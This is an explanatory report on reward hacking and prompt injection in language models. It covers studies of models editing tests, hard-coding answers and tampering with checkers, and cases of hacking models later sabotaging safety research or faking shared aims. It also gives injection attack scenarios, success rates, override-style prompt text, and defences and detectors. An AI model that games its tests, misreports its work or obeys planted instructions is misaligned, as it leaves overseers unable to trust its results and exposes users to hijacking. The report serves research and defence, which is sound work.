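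The difference probably comes from their training. Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight Llama and Qwen models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning alone. Only two learned to hack, including the 3B model that moved the target. The researchers then had models imitate solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They kept only the 15,599 solutions that passed the tests, but about 1.2 percent of these had passed by hacking. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, which had not learned to hack before, then reached hack rates of 80 to 90 percent during reinforcement learning, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

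The hacking also carried over to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues found that, among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share a monitoring model judged to be hacks rose from 3 to 38 percent. The models had learned to override a checker in Countdown, but on HumanEval they mostly hard-coded answers. Training that rewarded tampering had therefore made gaming more common too.

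### Hack-Verifiable Environments

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of exploits, none of which involves editing tests. The researchers placed 21 text games, such as Wordle and Battleship, inside a simulated file system and planted exploits in it. A program recorded whenever a model used one, so they didn't need another model to judge the runs. They tested twelve models in runs of three consecutive games and counted a run as hacked if the model used an exploit at least once.

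| Planted exploit | Average hack rate | Range across models | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a file that contains the answer | 12.7% | 0–56.3% | Gaming |
| Using a bug in the game's code | 34.8% | 8–50% | Gaming |
| Reading the opponent's private instructions | 17.5% | 0–60% | Gaming |
| Adding text to what the opponent reads | 3.8% | 0–31.4% | Observation attack on the opponent |

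The table classifies the failures by the definitions used here. In Wordle, the planted bug fills out a short guess with letters from the secret word. A model that uses the bug still has to enter the right word, and the game accurately records that it did. The last exploit also leaves the scoring intact, but it lets the model falsify what another agent sees. In a game about dividing two dollars, Gemini 3.1 Pro planned to insert an instruction telling its opponent to accept any offer, even $0.

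Average hack rates across all four exploits ranged from 8.5 percent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast. The prompts for this comparison mentioned the file system without saying which files were off limits, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model might open a file out of curiosity. But many of the hacks seem deliberate. Some models wrote that they had found a bug and would exploit it, and in a separate Wordle test in which models remembered earlier games, a model that had hacked once almost always did so again.

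The researchers tested explicit prohibitions by giving five models three puzzle games and three kinds of prompt. The first only asked the model to win, the second also told it to follow the rules, and the third forbade hacks and unintended behaviour. Hack rates fell with each stricter prompt but did not reach zero. Threatening to replace a model if it lost made little difference overall, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked less when threatened.

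Models also hacked less when the answer file was harder to find. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 read it in every run when the prompt told them where it was, but never when they had to look for it. A model with a low hack rate may therefore have been willing to use the exploit but failed to find it.

### Does cheating on tests spread?

An early study, Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), found that language models that learn to exploit easy flaws, such as a reward for flattery, sometimes go on to tamper with their own reward. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) cites it as evidence that hacking strategies can carry over to other tasks, and as a precedent for giving a model access to its own scoring to study what it does.

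In 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether learning to hack tests changes a model's other behaviour. They used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks with exploitable tests, and included hints about the exploits in the prompt. The models that learned to hack also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their trainers' aims. Of the several remedies the researchers tried, the most reliable was telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable. The model still hacked but did not develop the wider misbehaviour.

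*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the main result with Llama-3.3-70B and 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. The model could pass by quitting before the checks ran, which is tampering, or by hard-coding answers, which is gaming. The runs that learned to hack were hacking in nearly every attempt by the end.

The researchers then put the models in situations unrelated to coding. In one, a model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, and in another it could frame a colleague. On a combined misalignment score from 0 to 1, the five runs that had learned to hack scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Runs that never learned to hack showed no comparable increase during training. Because the hacking runs could use both kinds of exploit, the result doesn't show whether tampering leads to other misaligned behavior more readily than gaming does.

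### Locking the tests

The most direct remedy for tampering is to deny the model write access to its tests. Wu and Tang measured how this affects the model's later behaviour. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems, with and without the ability to replace the test function. They then gave every model that ability and counted how often each one used it.

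| Model | Write access in training | Hack rate with write access | Problems solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Yes | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | No | 2.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 1.9% | 6.8% |

Locking the tests during training stopped the model from editing them and from forming a habit of doing so. Wu and Tang acknowledge that this is generally simpler than the method they propose.

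Easier problems may be another remedy, given how the habit formed. At first, the models rewrote the tests badly, adding checks that their own programs failed. They then tried to solve the problems for a while, received little reward, and went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with statements that only printed text. When the problems were easier, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never went back to rewriting the tests, although Llama-3.2-3B still did.

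Locking the tests doesn't stop hard-coding, which requires no write access to them. It may also leave other routes to tampering open. In the coding-agent project *FrogNano* (2026), the grading software overwrites certain test files before it runs them, so weakening one doesn't affect the score. The researchers still record the attempt as evidence of intent. They separately flag agents that weaken unprotected tests or change the test software's settings.

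### Instructions and penalties

An instruction not to cheat is meant to change the model's behavior without removing the opportunity to cheat. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested this on eight recent models, using nine programming problems with faulty tests, such as tests that rejected valid answers. Gomez gave the models a written policy against hard-coding and editing tests, a tool for reporting faulty tests, both or neither, with 360 runs in each condition.

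| What the model received | Runs with hard-coding | Runs with edited tests | Total hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 35 | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool | 32 | 22 | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 12 | 23 | 9.7% |
| Both | 4 | 15 | 5.3% |

The policy cut hard-coding by 76 percent but test editing by only 34 percent. A one-sentence instruction in the prompt worked less well than the full policy, leaving a total hack rate of 16.9 percent. All the hacking that remained with both measures came from two Gemini models.

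In 70 of the 95 runs with edited tests, the model also submitted a correct solution. Gomez still counts these runs as hacking, and they are tampering under the definition used here. A human programmer might also correct a faulty test, which may be why the policy did less to stop edits. A careful programmer would tell somebody, so the reporting tool is a natural addition.

In Countdown-Code, Khalifa and colleagues added prohibitions on hacking to the training prompts of Qwen2.5-7B, which had already been trained to imitate o4-mini. Hacking fell below 20 percent, but the model also did worse at the task. With the stricter wording it stopped solving puzzles altogether, and with the milder wording its true reward settled near 40 percent.

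Reducing the reward for a hack worked better. A successful hack normally earned 1 point, and the researchers subtracted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Even with the largest penalty, a hack earned 0.25 points while an honest failure earned nothing, but hacking still fell below 20 percent and the model kept getting better at the puzzles. The penalty also reduced hacking on HumanEval from 38 to 15 percent. Removing the hacked examples before the model imitated them worked best. Hacking then stayed near zero, and the true reward reached about 0.78. This keeps the model from learning to hack, but someone has to check every example against the true task.

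### Permission during training

Inoculation prompting also targets the disposition, but by asking for the bad behaviour during training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2-7B to imitate solutions that were all hard-coded. They added an instruction to each training prompt, such as to write code that works only on the provided test case and fails on all other inputs. They then tested the model without that instruction.

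The idea is that if the prompt asks for a hard-coded answer, the model is following instructions when it gives one, so training is less likely to teach it to hard-code when nobody asks. The model hacked less and solved more problems than one trained without the instruction. With two of the four instructions tried, it solved more than it had before training. Unrelated instructions worked much less well, so the benefit didn't come merely from changing the prompt between training and testing. The wording can matter a great deal. In a separate experiment on flattery, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the method much less effective.

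Khalifa and colleagues applied the method to tampering by telling the model during reinforcement learning exactly how to override the checker. The model hacked in nearly every attempt with this instruction and almost never without it. Its true reward fell early in training and recovered only partly.

Jose and Stastny found that training models with permission to hack also prevented the wider misbehaviour. These models scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned to hack. In another replication, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

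Jose and Stastny also tried giving the permission before reinforcement learning. They trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model spoke favourably of hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to hack, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, higher than with no remedy. The model's stated approval of hacking was therefore a poor predictor of how later training would affect it.

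Inoculation may also hide a disposition instead of removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that versions of GPT-4.1 that had learned to write insecure code under an inoculation prompt still misbehaved under some other prompts, including harmless ones. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) warns that restoring the original phrase, or a close paraphrase, can bring the behaviour back.

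### Changing the model's activations

A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, at each layer. Researchers can look for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a concept and change the activations along it. Wu and Tang found a "shortcut" direction by comparing pairs of sentences about everyday work, such as one about closing support tickets without fixing the problem and one about fixing it properly. Rewritten tests scored high on this direction, so Wu and Tang used it to reduce rewards during training.

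Let *r* be the reward for an attempt and *z* its shortcut score, measured in standard deviations above the average for its group. In the more successful version of the method, an attempt with an above-average score receives

*r* × (1 − *α* × *σ*(*z*)),

where *σ* is a function that rises from 0.5 towards 1 as *z* increases from zero, and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. A successful hack normally earns 3.5. If its shortcut score is one standard deviation above average, it still earns about 0.9 when *α* is 1 but loses about 1.6 when *α* is 2. This probably explains why Phi-4-mini's hack rate was still 84 percent at the weaker setting but fell to 24.9 percent at the stronger one.

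For Llama-3.2-3B, the stronger setting reduced hacking from 78.9 to 15.1 percent. Both results are much better than no intervention, but locking the tests during training led to less hacking and better programming in both models.

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, left the model's training alone and changed its activations while it worked. They used Qwen3.5-27B on problems with deliberately wrong tests, where it hacked in 27 percent of 60 runs. One method, *capping*, acts only when the activations go too far in the hacking direction. If *h* is the list of activations, *v* the direction and *τ* the limit, the method replaces *h* with

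*h* − max(0, *v*·*h* − *τ*)*v*.

If the activations measure −3 along the direction and the limit is −8, the method shifts them by 5, to −8, but it leaves activations at −10 unchanged. With this limit, hacking fell to 3 percent, and the model solved 77 percent of the original problems with correct tests, up from 75 percent. Shifting every activation by a fixed amount instead eliminated hacking in the 60 runs and raised the share of original problems solved to 82 percent, though that difference could be due to chance.

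A written list of principles against hacking did almost as well, reducing the rate to 2 percent. But most of that gain disappeared when the researchers added a sentence telling the model that passing the tests was its only goal and that it should disregard any rule to the contrary. They argue that changing activations is more robust, but they didn't test it against the same sentence. Steering away from the hacking direction also made the model more inclined to finish and submit its work, so some of the reduction in hacking may have come from the model giving up on an impossible test sooner.

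## How do planted instructions mislead language-model agents?

A language model can get a better score by editing its own tests, but it gains nothing when text written by somebody else makes it fail. In a *prompt injection*, an outsider plants text in something the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a file, and the model treats it as an instruction. Security researchers call the attack *indirect* when the text reaches the model through a tool, and *direct* when the user tries to override the developer's instructions. Indirect injection resembles the swapped aisle signs, because the user has asked for something ordinary and doesn't know the planted text is there.

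*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction between direct and indirect prompt injection to a 2022 paper by Perez and Ribeiro and a 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues. AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, tests how vulnerable tool-using agents are to indirect prompt injection.

### Two instructions in one text

A language model takes in one long text and writes what should come next. To turn it into an agent, developers connect it to a program that runs the tool calls it writes and adds the results to the text. The same text therefore contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and everything the tools return.

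Suppose the warehouse manager uses such an agent to deal with email.

1. The manager asks for a list of the day's deliveries, sorted by arrival time.
2. The program adds this request to the developer's instructions and passes the whole text to the model, which asks for the new emails.
3. The program fetches three emails and adds them to the text. One is from a supplier of garden gnomes. It gives an arrival time of 4 p.m. and ends with a line asking any AI assistant to put gnomes at the top of every list.
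4. The model now has to continue a text that contains two instructions about the order of the list, one from the manager and one from the supplier.
5. If the model follows the supplier, the manager receives a neat list with the 4 p.m. delivery at the top.

The program can mark the emails to show where they came from, but the markers are also input, and they only help if the model has learned what they mean. The model also shouldn't ignore everything in an email that sounds like an instruction, because the manager will want to know if another supplier writes that a crate must stay upright.

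The possible harm depends on what else the agent can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages to an outside address. The attacker doesn't need to pick a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. Any agent that can both read private data and act on its user's behalf is exposed to this kind of attack.

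A user may never find out that a planted instruction misled their agent. In one scenario from Dziemian and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails. Text planted in a marketing email tells the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, which otherwise looks normal. The agent's log would record what happened, but such logs are usually too long and complex for people to check.

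### How planted text differs from a disturbed sensor

An outsider who plants instructions changes what the agent sees, as in a state-adversarial MDP, and the agent gains nothing by acting badly. The mathematics of that model is harder to apply to text, because changes to text have no natural size limit like the few metres of error in a GPS position. Adding the word "not" changes four characters and can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a page of planted nonsense may have no effect on the agent. A guarantee that holds for up to twenty altered characters would therefore be a poor guide to how much harm an outsider can do.

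An outsider can also use planted text to give the agent a new goal. Someone who shifts a walking robot's sensor readings can make it fall over or run the wrong way, but can't make it do anything beyond its range of movements. A language-model agent has learned to follow instructions in general, so an outsider who can plant text in its input can ask for almost anything its tools allow.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes attacks on an agent's *control flow*, which give it a different task, from attacks on its *data flow*, which give it false information while it continues the original task. If the gnome supplier falsely gave the arrival time as 6 a.m., that would be an attack on data flow, because the agent would still sort the list as the manager asked but would put the gnomes first. Swapping the aisle signs is also an attack on data flow, because the robot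 keeps delivering parcels but has the wrong information.

The line about gnomes, by contrast, contains no false statement. The email tool returned exactly what the supplier wrote, so a better tool would return the same thing. The agent's mistake is to give the supplier's request an authority that only the manager's should have. This fits the definition of an observation attack only loosely, because the observation can accurately record the email and still mislead the agent about what its user wants.

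### How often the attacks succeed

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, runs public competitions in which people try to hijack agents. Dziemian and colleagues describe one in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took a particular harmful action and hid it from the user.

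The attack success rate ranged from 0.5 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at the low rate for Opus 4.5, participants made about 12,000 attempts and succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign of levelling off.

The rules favoured the attackers, who could read the conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often agents fall victim in normal use. Most of the models also ran without extended reasoning, and the one model tested both ways seemed to do better with it.

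More capable models were not reliably safer. Scores on a hard science test correlated only weakly with resistance to the attacks, and with so few models the correlation could easily be chance. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time, while attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A single template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. This suggests a weakness in how language models in general learn to follow instructions, so one company is unlikely to fix it by patching its own model.

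Newer models resist these attacks much better. For the September 2026 system card, Gray Swan tried 1,804 attacks from its competitions on models that had not been targets in those competitions. Against Fable 5.1, tested without defences specific to prompt injection, an attacker succeeded 0.1 percent of the time with one attempt and 1.0 percent of the time with up to 15. With 15 attempts, the success rate was 9.2 percent against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24 and 53 percent against most others.

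A fixed set of attacks goes out of date, though. When Claude Opus 5 came out, its rate after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark was 2.0 percent, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In the September card it was 4.8 percent. The later test used a larger set of attacks and sometimes passed requests to an older model. The figures therefore aren't strictly comparable, but they show how much a rate depends on the test. Gray Swan keeps rerunning its competition for this reason, most recently in August 2026, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes.

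### Attackers that learn

Anthropic also reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains to find weaknesses. For the coding tests, Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models on the same scenarios used in the tests. The browser test replayed attacks developed against an older model. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

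| Test | Attempts per scenario | Without injection defences | With injection defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade | 200 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.05% (18 of 40) |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| Computer use, Shade | 200 | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) |
| Browser, replayed attacks | 10 | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |

The stronger attacker changes the results most. Opus 5 let through 0.4 percent of first attempts on the fixed benchmark, but 91 percent of the stronger Shade's attempts succeeded against it when its injection defences were off. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, since a real attacker rarely gets to train on the scenario it will attack. Even so, the result suggests that the zero in the last row should not be read as immunity.

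The coding results are also a weaker measure of Fable 5.1 itself than they seem, because a separate filter hands requests that might involve hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger Shade, the older model answered about 64 percent of requests, and every successful attack went through it. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly. The filter didn't divert requests at random, so the ones it left may have been easier to resist. But this safeguard against hacking requests clearly made the product more vulnerable to planted instructions.

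Other developers' figures are harder to compare. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of direct attacks from the company's own automated attacker and 3.77 percent of indirect attacks. These are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments and don't measure the chance of a breach in use. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 40 tasks, the success rate of attacks on undefended agents was 19.6 percent when graded by a language model and 15.4 percent when graded by a simpler automatic check.

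*INFUSE* also measured how well agents did their original tasks. A language model judged that GPT-4o-mini, an older model, completed 77.5 percent of them without planted text and 62.6 percent with it. Under executable tests, the figures were 37.5 and 31.7 percent. The difference between the two scoring methods was larger than the drop caused by the planted text.

### Why one attempt is the wrong measure

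An attacker can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt had an independent 0.5 percent chance of success, 200 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because some scenarios are much harder to break than others. VentureBeat reported that a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its screen without safeguards. If attempts were independent, eight would have raised this to 79 percent. The reported rate after 200 attempts was 78.6 percent, or 57.1 percent with safeguards. Attacks must have succeeded within a few attempts in some scenarios and almost never in many others.

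A run of failed attacks is weak evidence that an agent is safe. After 6,000 attempts failed in a public challenge, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) still advised against using an agent wherever an injection could do irreversible damage. Even if those attempts were a fair sample of future ones, zero successes in 6,000 is compatible with a true success rate of about 1 in 2,000. At that rate, an email sent to 100,000 inboxes read by agents would hijack about 50 of them. More skilled attackers could succeed more often.

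Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 that attackers who adapted to a defence often got past it, even when it had stopped every attack in earlier tests. That leaves developers with three broad approaches, which differ in what protection they can guarantee.

### Teaching the model whom to obey

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares the problem to one that operating systems solved long ago by giving some programs more privileges than others, so that not every program can change every file. A language model without such ranks treats a stranger's text like text from the system's owner. The paper proposes training models to follow the more privileged source when two instructions conflict. In the warehouse, the manager outranks the supplier, so a model trained this way would keep the list in order of arrival.

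The model needs some way to tell the ranks apart. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) compares several methods. One puts special markers where the instructions and the data begin. Another adds a learned signal of its rank to each piece of text as it enters the network. The paper's own method adds the signal to the network's intermediate representations, so the model doesn't have to rely only on a signal carried through from the input.

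*When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that developers now train models to give more weight to text labelled as coming from the system or the user, and that ordinary training conversations reinforce this tendency. If the program running the model wrongly labels an outsider's text as the user's, the same training makes the model more likely to obey it.

Ranking instructions adds little overhead when the agent is running and lets it read whatever it needs. But it is a learned tendency, so it isn't guaranteed to work on text unlike anything in training. Better training also might not close some gaps. If the manager never said how to sort the list, the supplier's request doesn't conflict with any of the manager's instructions on sorting. A false arrival time isn't an instruction, so ranking instructions doesn't protect against it.

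More training examples don't always help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and suggests that a large collection may repeat the same attack many times. Training walking robots on disturbed readings has also sometimes backfired.

### Filters on the way in and out

A second approach leaves the model unchanged and adds checks around it. Anthropic uses *probes* that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, and a separate classifier that can block a dangerous action. If the probes miss one attack in five and the classifier misses one in ten, one in fifty gets past both, provided their mistakes are unrelated. An attacker will look for text that evades both, so the real share may be higher.

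According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft does something similar with a product that screens for attacks and a technique called spotlighting, which sets untrusted text apart from the rest of the input.

Such checks can help a great deal. VentureBeat, citing the model's May 2026 system card, reported that safeguards cut the share of attacks that hijacked Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser from 31.5 to 0.5 percent. Against Shade, a stronger attacker, probes cut successful attempts on Opus 5 from 91 to 18 percent, but Shade still broke all 40 scenarios within its 200 attempts. Filters make attacks harder and give the defender more chances to notice one, but a persistent attacker can still succeed.

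Filters also flag harmless instructions by mistake. A filter strict enough to catch every line like the gnome supplier's would probably flag the request to keep a crate upright.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, assumes that planted text may fool any model that reads it. It therefore splits the work so that no model both reads untrusted text and decides what to do. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its three parts, which would handle the manager's request like this:

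1. A *privileged* model sees the manager's request but none of the emails. It writes a plan in the form of a short program, which fetches the emails, extracts a sender and an arrival time from each, sorts them by time and displays the list.
2. A *quarantined* model reads the emails and returns the senders and times. It has no access to tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and checks a security policy before every tool call.

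The supplier's line may still fool the quarantined model, but that model can return only a sender and a time. It can't change how the program sorts the list or add a step. If the plan included sending the list to somebody, the policy could forbid any address that came from an email. An ordinary sandbox, which limits the systems an agent can reach, is less precise. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out, a sandbox that allows email at all would let an injected instruction make the agent send private data in a plausible message.

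CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*. CaMeL's protection comes from the program's structure, so it doesn't depend on having seen a similar attack before. It also works with models whose owners don't allow retraining. Microsoft's FIDES likewise controls where information can flow.

This design makes the agent less flexible. If the manager asks the agent to do whatever head office requests in its latest email, the privileged model can't plan the steps, because it has no access to the email. Giving it access would let instructions planted in the email steer the agent again. Somebody also has to write the security policies, and a policy that is too loose will let harmful actions through.

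The guarantee also has technical limits. CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted version of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that some features of Python, such as variables that can change type while a program runs, make it hard to prove in advance where information will go.

Even a perfect version would protect only the choice of actions. If the supplier falsely writes that the gnomes arrived at 6 a.m., the quarantined model will extract that time, and the program will sort by it and put the gnomes at the top of the list. To catch the false time, the agent would need a source the supplier can't write to, such as the warehouse's gate log of lorry arrivals.

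## How can one tell which failure has occurred?

The gate log would show that the gnomes arrived at 4 p.m., not 6 a.m., but not why the agent's list was wrong. The supplier may have lied about the time, or the agent may have changed it if a list with the gnomes at the top earned it a better score. An investigator can tell these explanations apart by working out what would have happened if one thing had been different.

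### Three tests

- In the *payment test*, the investigator asks whether the scoring rule would still have paid if its inputs had been accurate. If so, the objective has a flaw, and the agent may have gamed it.
- In the *reference test*, the investigator asks whether the inputs would have been false if the agent had followed a harmless reference policy. If not, the agent made them false, which is tampering.
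- In the *outsider test*, the investigator asks whether the falsehood depended on another party's choice. If so, it is an observation attack or reward poisoning, depending on whether the false signal guided the agent's actions or its learning.

The table applies the tests to the warehouse. In the last column, the owners have corrected the rule so that it gives reward only for parcels in their proper aisles.

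| Question | Robot lifts and replaces one parcel | Robot plays a recording to the camera | Stranger swaps two signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the rule have paid on accurate inputs? | Yes | No | It did not pay |
| Would the signal have been false under a reference policy? | No signal was false | No | Yes |
| Did the falsehood depend on another party? | No signal was false | No | Yes |

Under the old rule, the payment test would also have been positive for the swapped signs, even though the flaw in that rule did not cause the mix-up. All three tests are therefore worth running, even when the payment test seems decisive.

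### What evidence the tests need

To apply the payment test, an investigator needs an untouched copy of the scoring rule, a way to rerun it, and an independent record of what really happened to run it on, such as a worker's count of the parcels. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof. The agent submitted an invalid proof along with a setting that switched off part of the check, and the grading program gave it full marks. An investigator who reran the weakened check would see the proof get full marks again and might conclude that the agent had gamed a poor rule, even though the original check would have rejected the proof.

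For the reference test, the investigator has to rerun the task with a different policy. This is fairly easy in software, where the investigator can restore a saved copy of the starting state. The owners of a warehouse robot can't rerun a night's work, so they would need a simulator or a second robot. They would also need many runs, because sensors sometimes fail by chance. If the camera freezes in 2 percent of shifts under the reference policy and 40 percent under the robot's own, the robot is probably causing the freezes. The reference policy should do the task in an ordinary way, because if it kept the robot still, every accidental knock to the camera during normal work would look like tampering.

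A log of who changed what is useful, but it can be misleading about who was responsible. In another of Zheng and colleagues' cases, an agent had to write a program that generated movements for a simulated two-legged robot. The program also rewrote the file describing the robot so that its parts weighed almost nothing, which made nearly any movement acceptable. The agent never changed that file directly. The file changed when the grading program ran the agent's submission, so a file log would list the grader as the source. The reference test correctly identifies the submission as the cause, because an ordinary submission would have left the file alone. The agent's edits were further evidence, since one of them did nothing except help the program find the file during grading.

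The outsider test needs records of everyone else who could have changed the signal, such as footage of the aisles or the history of a shared document. These records should be kept where neither the agent nor the outsider can alter them. The investigator then asks whether the signal would have been accurate if the agent had behaved the same way but the outsider had acted differently.

When two causes are each enough to falsify an image, testing them separately can miss both. Suppose a stranger hangs a photograph in front of the scoring camera on the same night that the robot starts its recording. The image would still have been false without the robot or without the stranger, so neither the reference test nor the outsider test identifies a cause. The investigator has to consider what the image would have shown if neither had interfered.

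### Why the score cannot settle it

A robot can earn the same points by playing a recording of forty parcels as by shelving forty parcels. Zheng and colleagues found a real case in which two agents received full marks for very different work. The task was to work out which billing records belonged to the same customers. One agent built a method for matching the records, while the other downloaded the hidden answers from a public website and submitted those. The second agent gamed the task, since the grader accurately recorded a correct answer but could not check where it came from.

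*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) concludes that one can judge hacking only from the *trajectory*, the full record of what the agent did, not from the reward. The no-free-lunch proof for corrupt rewards leads to a similar conclusion, because two worlds with opposite true rewards can produce identical observed rewards.

Checking only the start and end of a run is not enough either. Zheng and colleagues collected 456 runs from public tests of AI agents, and human reviewers found hacking in 314 of them. This rate is not typical, because the collection includes runs in which someone had prompted the agent to hack. The agents usually did some honest work first. The median first attempt at a hack came 60 percent of the way through a run, and the median first success at 76 percent.

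### What detectors find

Reading whole trajectories takes a long time, so researchers have built automatic detectors. For *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined eleven public datasets of hacked and honest behaviour. They gave 5,021 examples from six of these datasets to language models with no special training in detection, and each model estimated the probability that an example contained reward hacking. In the table, an estimate of at least 50 percent counts as an alarm. The table omits Grok 4.1 Fast, which the researchers could test on only part of the data.

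| Detector | Overall accuracy | Honest examples flagged | Accuracy on reward tampering | Accuracy on evaluation gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93.4% | 2.2% | 99.7% | 91.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 93.1% | 3.5% | 99.1% | 90.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89.9% | 6.4% | 99.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 86.1% | 6.2% | 98.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 75.3% | 35.3% | 57.8% | 85.6% |

The last two columns do not show that a detector can tell tampering from gaming. The categories came from the datasets' own labels, and the detectors only had to classify whether hacking had occurred. "Evaluation gaming" also includes rewriting tests, which this report defines as tampering. The near-perfect scores on tampering may also be weak evidence about tampering in general. That category has 334 examples, exactly the number that came from Countdown-Code, so the detectors were probably recognising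 a couple of simple tricks in a single number puzzle.

The four best detectors in the table were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on two datasets of long trajectories in which agents used tools. Those datasets differ from the others in several ways, so length may not be the reason, but they are the most like real agent work. Training a detector did not reliably help. Quan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on five of the six sources at a time and tested it on the one left out. Training made the model better at ranking hacked examples above honest ones in five of the six tests, but clearly worse in the other.

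Many detectors rely on agents describing their own hacks. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) is a dataset of command-line tasks with 3,632 trajectories in which agents exploited the scoring. When GPT-5.4 read the full trajectories, at a setting that flagged 5 percent of honest runs, it caught 82 percent of the hacks. It caught 62 percent after the researchers rewrote the agents' comments to remove mentions of hacking, and 44 percent when they deleted the comments and left only the actions and their results. Even the 82 percent is inflated, because the agents were instructed to hack and the detector could read those instructions.

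The 5 percent false alarm rate is also a serious problem when hacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 runs contained a hack, a detector with the highest of these detection rates would flag 82 hacked runs and 495 honest ones, so about six out of seven flags would be wrong.

In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a much smaller network on the same dataset, after removing trajectories in which the agent still mentioned its instructions to hack. The network caught 83 percent of hacks with 5 percent false alarms, at perhaps a ten-thousandth of the cost of GPT-5.4. It caught only 9 percent when the agents' comments were removed, and a version trained without comments caught 23 percent. The researchers also had another model rewrite the comments in 30 hacked trajectories in neutral language, without changing the actions. The detector missed seven that it had caught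 before the rewrite.

Some detectors report which type of failure has occurred. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) describes a detector for each of six categories of hacking in games and simulated robots. On 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, 78 percent of the alarms were correct, and the detectors found 82 percent of the hacked episodes. For tampering alone, the figures were 72 and 75 percent.

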